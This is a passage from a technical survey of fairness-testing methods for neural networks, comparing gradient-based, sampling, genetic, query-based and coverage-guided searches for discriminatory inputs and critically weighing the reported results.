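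This comparison fixed the number of trials per seed, although the abstract claims the same reasonable time. Each successful seed gets another 1,000 trials, so a tool that finds more seeds also runs more tests. On Census Income with age protected, ADF's global phase found 658 seeds and AEQUITAS's found 101. ADF's advantage shrinks to about a factor of two when the tools are compared by time, since on average it needed 49% of AEQUITAS's time to produce 1,000 discriminatory inputs. In a separate test with a 500-second limit, ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs as Symbolic Generation, which approximates the network near an input with a decision tree and solves for inputs on other branches.

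### EIDIG: fewer and cheaper gradients

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), by a different group from the ADF team, keeps the two phases and makes them faster. Its tool, EIDIG, differs from ADF in three ways.

EIDIG takes the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss $J$ that depends on one output $f$ is $J'(f)\,\nabla f$, so the loss only rescales or reverses the output's gradient. ADF's global phase uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so computing the rescaling is unnecessary.

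In the global phase, EIDIG adds momentum. Instead of the latest gradient alone, it follows a running total

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \nabla f(x_t), \qquad 0 < \mu < 1,$$

with another for the partner. If a feature's gradient keeps changing sign, its contributions largely cancel, and a search that walks onto a flat region keeps going for a while. A search that starts on a flat region gets no help, because its total starts at zero.

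EIDIG computes gradients less often in the local phase. Neighbouring inputs usually have similar gradients, so it reuses earlier information instead of starting afresh at each of the 1,000 trials.

The EIDIG paper reports 19.11% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method, with a speed-up of 121.49%. Later comparisons by other groups suggest that the gain in speed is more dependable than the gain in inputs found. In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran EIDIG and ADF on eight combinations of dataset and attribute. EIDIG found 1% to 72% more discriminatory inputs than ADF and was faster in all eight.

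### NeuronFair: objectives inside the network

Zheng and colleagues blame vanishing gradients for many of the seeds on which ADF and EIDIG fail. To get the gradient of an output, a computer multiplies derivatives layer by layer back to the input, and the product can become tiny. The last layer alone can cause this. If the network gives a class probability $p$, the final step contributes a factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p = 0.999$. (This problem is distinct from the cancellation between two inputs in one linear region, which the previous section derived.)

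Their tool, NeuronFair, starts the calculation at a hidden layer and so leaves out the factors that come after it. It first looks for neurons that respond to the protected attribute. For many pairs $(x_i, x'_i)$ that differ only in that attribute, it computes each neuron's average change in activation,

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_k(x_i) - h_k(x'_i)| ,$$

where $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$. It selects the layer with the largest changes overall and, within it, the "biased neurons" whose change exceeds a threshold. In one Census network the threshold was 0.33, after rescaling to between 0 and 1, and about a third of the layer's neurons exceeded it.

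The search then maximises

$$-\sum_{k \in B} h_k(x') \log h_k(x),$$

where $B$ contains the biased neurons and a random 5% of the layer, which NeuronFair redraws from time to time for variety. A term is large when a neuron is strongly active for $x'$ and barely active for $x$. NeuronFair also uses momentum, and it moves by the sign of the two gradients' sum, so it doesn't have to skip features on which they disagree.

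The test compared NeuronFair with EIDIG and ADF on five tabular datasets: Census Income, German Credit, Bank Marketing, the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS and the medical dataset MEPS. The networks had five or eight hidden layers, and the searches were limited to 1,000 seeds, with up to 40 global and 1,000 local steps. On Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute, NeuronFair found 122,370 discriminatory inputs, EIDIG 57,386 and ADF 33,365. NeuronFair found the most in seven of the eight cases. The exception was COMPAS, where it found 11,232 and EIDIG found 13,451.

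Nearly all of NeuronFair's improvement came from the global phase. On Census Income with sex protected, 1,000 global trials produced 864 discriminatory inputs for NeuronFair, 404 for EIDIG and 261 for ADF. In the local phase, 1,000 trials around each seed produced 143, 142 and 128, respectively. The experiments don't isolate the cause. ADF's global phase uses only the gradient's signs, so small gradients don't affect it unless they are rounded to zero. The extra seeds could equally come from momentum, the random neurons or the new direction rule.

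NeuronFair also works on images. It trains a classifier for sex or race and alters the pixels until the classifier's prediction changes. The altered image is the partner $x'$, although it may not look like a person of another sex or race.

### DICE: grading discrimination

ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all end with a yes-or-no check. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank inputs by severity and give the search a smoother objective. Their tool, DICE, pairs an input's unprotected features with every combination of protected values at once. Census Income has 90 such combinations, from two sexes, five races and nine age groups.

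For each input, DICE runs the network on every combination of protected attribute values and sorts the scores into clusters so that no two scores in a cluster differ by more than 0.025. If there are $k$ clusters, it assigns the input $\log_2 k$ bits of discrimination. A single cluster gives zero bits, since the protected attributes then make almost no difference to the score. With 16 combinations, four clusters give 2 bits and 16 clusters give the maximum of 4.

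Monjezi and colleagues also define a version based on Shannon entropy, which takes the sizes of the clusters into account:

$$\log_2 m - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{m} \log_2 n_i ,$$

where $m$ is the number of combinations and $n_i$ the size of cluster $i$. The two versions can rank people differently. Four clusters of four get 2 bits from both. Clusters of sizes 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 get 1.875 bits from the entropy formula but $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ from the simple count. DICE searches with the count, and uses the distance between clusters to break ties.

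The bits measure how strongly the score depends on protected attributes, but neither number measures individual discrimination as defined earlier. With a decision threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90 and 0.95 lead to the same decision although they lie in different clusters, while scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions but can share a cluster. A tester therefore still has to compare the decisions.

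To increase the number of clusters, the global phase takes two versions from the largest cluster and changes the features on which their gradients have the same sign, to try to split the cluster. Monjezi and colleagues give a simpler reason for the sign rule than the ADF paper does: both versions get the same change, so opposing gradients would cancel. The local phase passes the input to a general-purpose optimiser, which tries to move the highest and lowest clusters further apart.

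The evaluation of DICE used ten datasets and six-layer networks. In one hour on Census Income, DICE raised the number of clusters from about 14 to 36. Only about six of the roughly 230,000 inputs it generated reached the highest level, which gives developers a short list to examine first. In a comparison on ordinary individual discrimination, each tool ran for 15 minutes per protected attribute. With sex protected in Census Income, DICE found 79,000 discriminatory inputs, NeuronFair 21,600, ADF 18,200 and AEQUITAS 10,400. DICE took longer to find its first one, averaging 1.5 seconds against 0.03 for AEQUITAS.

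In the same experiment, given equal time, ADF found more discriminatory inputs than NeuronFair in 12 of the 21 cases and tied in two.

### Retraining on the inputs found

Zhang and colleagues added a random 5% of ADF's discriminatory inputs to the training data and retrained. They then drew inputs at random and measured the share that was discriminatory. With age as the protected attribute, the share fell from 10.88% to 2.26% on Census Income and from 27.93% to 12.05% on German Credit. The average reduction over six cases was 57.2%. Retraining on AEQUITAS's inputs gave a reduction of 45.1%, about 12 percentage points less, although ADF had found 25 times as many inputs.

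The reduction for the text networks was measured differently because random words rarely make a meaningful comment. Of a separately generated set of discriminatory comments, 60.2% stopped being discriminatory.

The EIDIG paper reports a reduction of 80.03%, and Zheng and colleagues report 87.24%. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the same networks on inputs generated by the other tools, using 10% of each tool's output, and got reductions of 83.30% for ADF, 84.49% for EIDIG and 81.18% for AEQUITAS. The tools differed by about six points in these experiments, but ADF's result was 26 points higher than the 57% in its original paper. The figures from separate papers therefore don't show steady progress.

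DICE forces individual neurons on or off, measures how the number of clusters changes, and then holds the most influential neuron on or off without retraining the network. Depending on the dataset, this removed between 5% and 64% of the clusters and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

### The same methods in 2025

Quan, Li and colleagues, in *Dissecting Global Search* (2025), re-tested ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair on five tabular datasets and 16 choices of protected attributes, some of which combined two attributes. The three tools found similar numbers of discriminatory inputs on average, at 140,958, 145,420 and 138,038 respectively. They differed much more in individual cases. On LSAC, a dataset of law students, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF found 77,172 and EIDIG only 30,371.

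The results for one standard case, Census Income with sex protected, show how little a count from a single paper can settle.

| Tested by | Budget | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 global attempts, 1,000 local trials per seed found | 47,644 | not tested | not tested |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 seeds, up to 40 global and 1,000 local steps | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
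| Monjezi and colleagues | 15 minutes | 18,200 | not tested | 21,600 |
| Quan and colleagues | 1,000 seeds, up to 10 global and 1,000 local steps | 50,331 | 57,130 | 22,366 |

The NeuronFair paper reports a count more than five times the one Quan and colleagues obtained for the method. Each group trained its own network, and the number of global steps differed, so the table does not show which difference matters more.

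Quan and colleagues left DICE out of the main comparison because, in their trial, it took over four times as long to find only slightly more inputs. That result is hard to reconcile with DICE's clear lead in the 15-minute test.

They also asked how to divide a fixed amount of search between the phases. They compared 100 seeds with 1,000 local trials each to 500 seeds with 200 each, so the total was 100,000 local trials in both cases. Using 500 seeds gave 56% to 61% more discriminatory inputs for all three tools. This calculation does not include the work of finding the seeds, which they consider small. Earlier tools instead stopped after finding one discriminatory input per seed and then ran up to 1,000 trials around it.

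Quan and colleagues' own tool, GRFT, concentrates on the global phase and uses no gradients. Its genetic algorithm keeps the best of 100 variants and recombines them, so it can find many discriminatory inputs from one seed. The local phase is a plain random walk. GRFT found 358,843 discriminatory inputs on average. Quan and colleagues say it found the most in every case, but their table shows that EIDIG found more in two of the 16, including Bank Marketing (257,761 to 138,389). GRFT ran for 68 seconds on average, compared with 11,457 for EIDIG and 40,573 for ADF. Part of that difference comes from implementation, since GRFT processes its seeds in batches and the gradient tools process theirs one by one.

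One experiment combined phases from different tools. On 1,000 Census seeds with 100 local steps, GRFT found 13,079 discriminatory inputs in 1.8 seconds. With EIDIG's gradient-guided local phase in place of the random walk, it found 23,039 but took 706 seconds. Gradients therefore made each trial more productive, but the random walk found far more discriminatory inputs per second because its trials were much faster. The random walk could lose this advantage on a network so large that each run is slow.

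For retraining networks to discriminate less, changing the protected attribute in existing data appears to work far better than collecting hundreds of thousands of discriminatory inputs through search. Quan and colleagues retrained networks on EIDIG's discriminatory inputs and searched them again. Discrimination had fallen by 77% when measured with EIDIG, but by only 52% when measured with GRFT. They also tried a method that needs no search, in which they copied each training record and changed the protected attribute in the copy but kept the correct answer the same. In networks trained this way, GRFT found about 7,200 discriminatory inputs on average, compared with about 147,000 in those retrained on EIDIG's inputs. Average accuracy was 79.1% and 79.9%, respectively.

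## Sampling, evolutionary and surrogate-guided search

ADF and the other gradient tools need access to the network's parameters. A regulator testing a bank's model, or a bank that bought its model from a supplier, may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Search methods that work under this restriction differ mainly in how much they use earlier outputs to choose new inputs.

### Random sampling with Themis

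Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis, which ignores earlier answers when it picks the next input. It draws an input uniformly at random from the permitted values and runs the model on it. It then tries other values of the protected attributes until one changes the decision or none remain. The share $p$ of inputs whose decision changes is an estimate of how common discrimination is in the whole input domain. Themis stops when the margin of error

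$$z \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

falls below a bound that the user sets, where $r$ is the number of inputs drawn so far and $z$ depends on the desired confidence. When no input has been discriminatory, $p$ is zero and so is the margin, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample size.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models trained on Census Income or German Credit, 12 of which used methods designed to avoid discrimination. One of the 12, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, gave a different decision for 11.27% of inputs when only the gender was changed. Yet the shares of men and women with a favourable decision differed by 0.52 percentage points, because the tree favoured men in some cases and women in others, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

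Testing one attribute at a time can also miss discrimination. In another model, changing race alone affected 0.05% of decisions, but allowing both race and country to change affected 98.1%. A tool that replaces one protected attribute at a time, as ADF's pseudocode does, would miss most of these cases.

Themis can search for every set of features on which a model discriminates above a chosen threshold. Two applicants who differ only in race still count as a pair when both race and country may change, so adding features to a set never lowers its discrimination score. Once a set passes the threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, or 26 by the geometric mean, which gives extreme cases less weight.

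### AEQUITAS: learning which moves work

Themis draws each input independently, even if it has just found a violation and there are probably more nearby. AEQUITAS, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) describe in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, uses uniform sampling only in its global phase. Its local phase takes a walk from each discriminatory input found:

1. It picks an unprotected feature $j$ with probability $w_j$.
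2. It lowers that feature by one unit with probability $q_j$, and otherwise raises it by one unit.
3. It checks whether the new input is discriminatory, updates the probabilities, and continues from the new input whatever the result.

The simplest version of AEQUITAS never updates the probabilities. The "semi-directed" version changes $q_j$ by 0.001 after each step to favour a direction that succeeded or disfavour one that failed. The "fully directed" version also adds 0.001 to $w_j$ after a success and rescales the feature probabilities to sum to 1.

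Udeshi and colleagues compared these versions with uniform sampling on six classifiers trained on census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They report the following results for the one neural network among the six.

| Search | Share of generated inputs that were discriminatory | Time to find 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.35% | 6,157 s |
| AEQUITAS, fixed probabilities | 2.15% | 760 s |
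| AEQUITAS, semi-directed | 2.39% | 432 s |
| AEQUITAS, fully directed | 2.90% | 208 s |

Staying near known violations raised the share sixfold, and updating the probabilities raised it by only another third, for an eightfold rise in total. The time fell by a factor of 30, which the higher share alone can't explain. Across all six classifiers, the fully directed version raised the share by a factor of 4 to 20.

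AEQUITAS keeps the same probabilities when it moves to another starting input. Zhang and colleagues object that a feature can affect different inputs differently, so one set of probabilities is unlikely to suit them all. In the loan network, a walk that starts at an income of 25 should go up, while one that starts at 32 should go down. Wang and colleagues add that reinforcing successful moves makes AEQUITAS retrace its paths, so it finds fewer new violations the longer it runs.

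### Symbolic generation: a decision tree as a local map

Symbolic execution reaches a new path through a program by reversing one of the conditions it collected for an earlier input and solving for an input that satisfies the resulting set. A neural network has no such readable conditions. In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2019) get them from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network near one input. They use LIME, which explains a single prediction by running the network on similar inputs and fitting a simple model to the outputs. From these explanations they build a decision tree in which each condition has a confidence value.

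Suppose loan applications also list years in the current job, and the tree path for one refused application has the conditions $s = 1$, income at most 32, and more than three years in the job. The method can use this path in two ways.

- To look for a first violation, it reverses a condition with high confidence, such as the one on income. It keeps the conditions above it in the tree and drops those below. The new input should then reach a different part of the model.
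- After finding a violation, it reverses an unprotected condition with low confidence, such as the one on years in the job, and keeps all the others. This condition probably has little effect on the decision, so the new input is likely to be discriminatory as well.

A constraint solver then produces an application that satisfies the new conditions. The method follows up known violations first, then tries fresh training records, and explores new paths last.

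Agarwal and colleagues compared symbolic generation with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, using up to 1,000 inputs each. They first corrected Themis's code, which had counted duplicate inputs. On average, 30.3% of the inputs from symbolic generation were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% of those from Themis. For sex in the census data, symbolic generation found 462 discriminatory inputs and Themis found 1. All the models were logistic regressions, which are much simpler than neural networks. The limit of 1,000 inputs excludes the queries that LIME makes to explain each input, so the two methods did not have equal numbers of queries.

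Nearly all the violations came from following up earlier ones. For gender in German Credit, 597 of the 598 discriminatory inputs came from this follow-up, and the search for new paths never ran.

### ExpGA and genetic search

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, also use explanations, but only to choose where the search starts. Their tool, ExpGA, explains the model's predictions to find seed inputs that small changes are likely to make discriminatory. A genetic algorithm then searches from these seeds.

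An explanation helps because it estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. If sex contributed a lot, changing it should change the score a lot, and the search only has to find a point where the two scores fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. In the loan network, changing the applicant's sex changes the score by 30 at an income of 10 but has no effect at an income of 50. The applicant with an income of 10 is the more promising seed, although the bank refuses both the male and female versions at that income.

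A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many rounds. Applying one to discriminatory pairs requires a few choices, for which a simple design would be:

- Encoding: each candidate is a list of unprotected feature values. The tester fills in the protected values afterwards, so one candidate stands for a whole pair and every pair is admissible.
- Fitness: the violation margin $V_{\text{disc}}$ tells the algorithm which candidates to keep.
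- Crossover: a new candidate takes some of its feature values from one parent and the rest from another.
- Mutation: the algorithm changes a few values at random, which introduces values that no parent had.

Suppose, for example, that the bank adds savings to income before computing the score. The discriminatory totals then run from 25 to just under 32.5. Candidate A has an income of 20 and savings of 2, for a total of 22 and a margin of $-3$. Candidate B has an income of 36 and savings of 10, for a total of 46 and a margin of $-21$. Neither is discriminatory, but crossover can combine A's income with B's savings to produce a candidate that is, with a total of 30 and a margin of 5. A mutation that raises A's savings from 2 to 6 also produces a discriminatory candidate, with a total of 26 and a margin of 1.

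Crossover helps here because the effects of income and savings add up, so a value that is good in one candidate remains good in another. If the effect of one feature depends strongly on the others, mixing two candidates can lose what made each of them good.

Fan and colleagues point out that ExpGA needs no information about the model except its prediction probabilities, which it uses because yes-or-no decisions are too coarse to measure fitness. They report that ExpGA was more efficient and effective than four earlier approaches on tabular and text data.

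### Regression: searching for the largest gap

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or a waiting time, so there is no decision to change. Udeshi and colleagues define discrimination in a way that still applies: an input is discriminatory if changing its protected attributes moves the output by more than a threshold $\gamma$. Instead of fixing $\gamma$ in advance, a tester can search for the largest gap,

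$$G = \max_{z,\,a,\,a'} |f(z,a) - f(z,a')| ,$$

where $z$ contains the unprotected features and $a$ and $a'$ are protected values. The gap itself can serve as the fitness in a genetic algorithm. This objective misled the search for discriminatory decisions in the loan network, but it is the right one if the score itself matters. The gap there is 40 at an income of 0, shrinks steadily as income rises, and disappears at 40.

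Every pair found gives a lower bound on $G$ and refutes the property for every $\gamma$ below its gap.

Random sampling works well here when there are few features. Nine random incomes between 0 and 100 give a largest gap of about 30 on average, and 99 give about 39. With more features, random sampling can fail completely. Suppose there are ten features, and a pair comes close to the maximum gap only if every feature lies in the best tenth of its range. One random input in ten billion meets this condition. If the features contribute to the gap separately, a search can instead change one feature at a time and keep each improvement, which takes about ten tries per feature, or 100 in total. Much of this advantage disappears if the features interact, because a change that helps now may have to be undone later.

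### MAFT: gradients from queries

MAFT, the tool that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps EIDIG's two phases but estimates the gradient instead of computing it from the network's parameters. For each feature $i$, it raises that feature by a small amount $h$ and measures how far the output moves:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. With $n$ features, this takes $n$ queries for the changed inputs and one for the original. The search needs a gradient for both members of the pair, so it makes $2(n+1)$ queries each time. That is 26 for the 12 features of Census Income and 276 for the 137 features of MEPS. A faster version runs all the changed inputs as one batch. This saves time on a graphics processor, but a tester who pays for each query saves nothing.

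In exact arithmetic, a smaller $h$ gives a better estimate of the slope. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$, an $h$ of 0.001 gives 4.001, where the true slope is 4. But on a computer, if $h$ is too small, the change in output is lost to rounding. MAFT did worse than ADF when $h$ was $10^{-6}$ or less, and its results were stable from just above $10^{-5}$ up to 10. Wang and colleagues recommend 1, the smallest step between two values in their preprocessed data.

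A large step can even help on flat regions. ADF gets stuck in the loan network at an income of 15, but a finite difference with $h = 10$ gives a slope of 0.5 there, because the score for $s = 0$ rises from $-5$ at 15 to 0 at 25. With $h = 1$, the estimate would still be zero.

Wang and colleagues tested MAFT on six-layer networks, using seven datasets and 14 choices of protected attribute. MAFT found 5.58% more discriminatory inputs than EIDIG and 7.92% more than ADF, but neither difference was statistically significant. Access to the network's parameters therefore gave EIDIG and ADF no measurable advantage in the number of violations found. However, MAFT found 15.91% fewer discriminatory inputs per second than EIDIG.

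Wang and colleagues also claim in their abstract that MAFT improves on existing query-only methods by about 14.69 times in effectiveness and 32.58 times in efficiency. These figures come from comparisons with different tools. MAFT found 14.69 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS, but 28.41% fewer per second. The efficiency figure comes from a smaller test against symbolic generation, which is very slow.

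If the model returns only decisions, Wang and colleagues suggest treating each decision as a probability of 0 or 1. The estimated gradient is then zero unless a single step changes the decision.

### Does guided search beat random sampling?

Guided search usually finds many more violations than random sampling in the same number of tests, but the advantage is much less clear if the tester needs only one. AEQUITAS samples uniformly until it finds its first discriminatory input, so it can't find one any sooner than Themis. Random sampling was also fast enough on the neural network that Udeshi and colleagues tested. Since 0.35% of inputs were discriminatory, it needs about 290 inputs on average to find one, which takes about 0.6 seconds at the measured speed.

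Guidance can even make a search slower to find its first violation. On a fraud-detection dataset with age protected, Themis found three discriminatory inputs and symbolic generation found none. On Bank Marketing, symbolic generation found one and Themis found none. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

ADF uses gradients before it has found a violation, so it could in principle do better than random sampling. When Zhang and colleagues tested Census Income with age protected, 658 of ADF's 1,000 seeds led to a violation, compared with 101 of AEQUITAS's 1,000 random inputs. But each of ADF's 342 failed seeds took ten checks and each successful one took at least one, so at most 16% of its checks found a violation, compared with 10% for random inputs. That is at most a 1.6-fold improvement, not counting the computation needed for the gradients. Violations were common in this network,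 however, and gradients may help more where random inputs almost never find one.

Part of ADF's remaining advantage may come from its seeds, which are training records. Agarwal and colleagues found that, without any search, training records were discriminatory 1.5 to 4 times as often as random inputs on four of their logistic regressions. For sex in the census data, for example, 20 of 500 training records were discriminatory, compared with 5 of 500 random inputs.

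With the full search switched on, the choice of seeds mattered much less. Among 1,000 inputs, the search found this many violations:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Training records as seeds | Random inputs as seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 420 | 310 |
| German Credit, age | 359 | 365 |
| Census, sex | 176 | 195 |
| Car rentals, gender | 801 | 803 |

Random seeds did slightly better in three of the four cases. Good seeds lead to a first violation sooner, but after that the search mostly explores near what it has already found.

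Comparisons at equal numbers of tests also don't account for how many queries each method needs. With sex as the protected attribute, checking 1,000 local trials takes 2,000 queries. MAFT re-estimates its gradients as often as every five trials, which can add 5,200 queries on Census Income and 55,200 on MEPS. With the same number of queries, a random walk could make up to 3.6 times as many trials on Census Income and almost 29 times as many on MEPS. To find as many violations per query, MAFT's success rate per trial would have to be higher by the same factor.

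Results are mixed when the methods are given equal time. In the 15-minute test by Monjezi and colleagues, ADF found 1.75 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS on Census Income. In the experiment by Quan and colleagues, a random walk found far more discriminatory inputs per second than EIDIG's local phase, although batch processing may account for part of the difference.

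## Coverage-guided search over pairs of inputs

Most of the searches described so far concentrate near violations they have already found, so they can return thousands of discriminatory inputs with the same cause. Coverage measures how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests has exercised. A coverage-guided search favours inputs that exercise something new, which directs it away from violations it has already found.

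The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. This measure says little about a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. When Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran 15 networks on ten random inputs each, those inputs executed every line of code. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test:

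$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|},$$

where $T$ is the set of tests and $N$ the set of neurons. (The formula printed in the paper says "for all" tests, but the text makes clear that one is enough.) With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most a third of the neurons.

A typical coverage-guided search repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick an input from a pool that starts with a few seeds, and change it at random.
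2. Run the network and record which neurons are active.
3. Add the new input to the pool if it activates a neuron that no earlier test activated. Otherwise discard it.
4. Check separately whether the output is wrong.

The search creates new inputs by changing those in the pool, so it can reach unfamiliar behaviour in small steps. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter, a tool that follows this scheme with finer versions of neuron coverage. One version divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts the sections that the tests have reached.

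High neuron coverage can be easy to get. In the loan network, a single applicant with $s = 1$ and an income of 35 activates both hidden neurons, so one test gives 100% coverage with a threshold of zero. This applicant and the partner at $s = 0$ have scores of 5 and 10, so both get the loan and the pair does not reveal a violation.

### DeepXplore: one input, several networks

Networks trained for the same task should usually agree. DeepXplore looks for inputs on which they disagree, so the tester doesn't have to label each input by hand. The relation is between different networks' outputs on the same input, as in the agreement properties that Shriver and colleagues tested.

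The search starts from an input $x$ that all the networks put in class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet, and follows the gradient of

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$ and $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$. The first term keeps the other networks at $c$, the second pushes $F_j$ away from it, and the third activates the neuron. From 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks.

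Pei and colleagues also measured the coverage term's contribution by switching it off ($\lambda_2 = 0$) in three experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Experiment | Disagreements, without and with the coverage term | Neuron coverage | Average distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 |
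| 3 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 |

Adding the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14% and raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the inputs were more diverse. But they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its seed, and images far from their seeds can still all expose the same fault.

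A tester could search for individual discrimination by applying the same objective to the two-copy network, where a disagreement between the copies reveals a discriminatory pair. The search would probably take longer or fail when the attribute has little influence, since DeepXplore slows down as its networks become more alike. On average, it needed 257 steps to find an input on which two networks disagreed when their training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 616 steps when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, it found no such input within 1,000 steps.

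### Counting pairs of activation patterns

Neuron coverage does not depend on how inputs are paired. If a tester swaps partners among the pairs in a test set, the coverage stays the same, although the new pairs may not be admissible. Measuring how well tests exercise a relation requires looking at both runs of each pair together.

One way to do this uses activation patterns. An input's activation pattern is the list of ReLU neurons that are active for it, and inputs with the same pattern lie in the same linear region. A network with ten ReLU neurons has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns and $1{,}024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ ordered pairs of patterns. Suppose a tester runs 1,024 input pairs in which the first inputs cover every pattern once, and so do the second inputs. Each side then has full coverage, but the tests have covered less than 0.1% of the maximum number of pattern pairs. Comparing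 every first input with every second input would cover them all, but most of those comparisons would break the precondition, for example by matching applicants with different incomes.

These figures are upper limits. If the ten neurons form a single layer and the network has two continuous inputs, ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 3,136 ordered pairs of patterns can occur. The precondition rules out more pairs. The loan network has four patterns and so 16 ordered pairs, but two applicants with the same income and different sex can produce only three of them: one for incomes below 20, one for incomes between 20 and 40, and one for incomes above 40.

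### Criteria defined on two inputs

Larger networks have far too many patterns to cover. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, therefore look at two neurons at a time. They adapt MC/DC, a criterion that aviation guidance prescribes for the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the network version, a neuron is the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. Each requirement needs two inputs, and the neurons must change between them as follows.

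| Criterion | Chosen neuron in the earlier layer | Other neurons in that layer | Chosen neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-Sign | switches on or off | keep their state | switches on or off |
| Sign-Value | switches on or off | keep their state | changes greatly in value but keeps its state |
| Value-Sign | changes in value but keeps its state | keep their state | switches on or off |
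| Value-Value | changes in value but keeps its state | keep their state | changes greatly in value but keeps its state |

The tester decides what counts as a great change. The experiments used a minimum ratio of 2 for Sign-Value coverage and 5 for Value-Value coverage.

One of the tested networks has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. It has up to $2^{152}$ activation patterns, more than $10^{45}$, but only $67 \times 22 + 22 \times 63 = 2{,}860$ pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. Full Sign-Sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that changes sign between two inputs must be active for one of them.

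Sun and colleagues describe Sign-Sign coverage as evidence that one neuron independently affects another, but their own worked example meets the criterion without showing this. A neuron in the second hidden layer computes $2v_1 - 7v_2 + v_3$ from the three neurons before it. Between the two inputs, $v_1$ goes from 0.4 to 0 and switches off, $v_2$ goes from 0 to 2, and $v_3$ stays off. The sum falls from 0.8 to $-14$, so the later neuron switches off too. Under the criterion, this counts as an effect of $v_1$, because $v_2$ counts as active at exactly zero and so doesn't change state. But the $-14$ comes entirely from $v_2$. If only $v_1$ had changed, the sum would have been 0 and the later neuron would still have counted as active.

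The attribution is correct for the discriminatory pair at an income of 30 in the loan network, because changing $s$ from 0 to 1 switches on $h_2$, leaves $h_1$ at 10, and reverses the decision. If the tester treats the final score as the later neuron and allows only pairs that differ in $s$, the pairs that meet the Sign-Sign requirement for $h_2$ are exactly the discriminatory ones, so covering that requirement means finding a violation.

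Sun and colleagues reached Sign-Sign coverage of 86.7% to 100% on ten networks trained on MNIST. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial, meaning that the two images were close together but the network classified them differently.

### Concolic testing and the Lipschitz requirement

To generate such tests, a solver can work out an input that meets a given requirement. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic": the method alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving constraints. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a single input and a list of coverage requirements, and repeat these steps:

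1. Run the network on all the tests so far, and choose the unmet requirement and the test that comes closest to meeting it. For neuron coverage, this is the inactive neuron nearest to switching on.
2. Keep every neuron in the earlier layers in its current state and reverse the state of the chosen neuron. The network up to that point is now affine, so a linear-programming solver can find the nearest input that satisfies these conditions, if there is one.
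3. Add the new input to the tests if it is close enough to an input with a known correct class.

If the solver finds no such input, the requirement may still be achievable with other states in the earlier layers. On MNIST, with a 12-hour time limit, this method reached 97.6% neuron coverage. DeepXplore reached only 81% to 83% but finished in seconds.

The requirements can also mention two inputs. For a constant $c$ and a small region $X$ around an image, the Lipschitz requirement is

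$$\exists x_1, x_2 \in X : \ \|N(x_1) - N(x_2)\| - c\,\|x_1 - x_2\| > 0 .$$

A pair that meets it refutes the claim that the output never changes by more than $c$ times the change in the input. The left-hand side is a violation margin, so a test that covers this requirement is a violating pair. (The published formula refers to the values of the input layer, which would make the ratio always 1, so it presumably means the outputs.)

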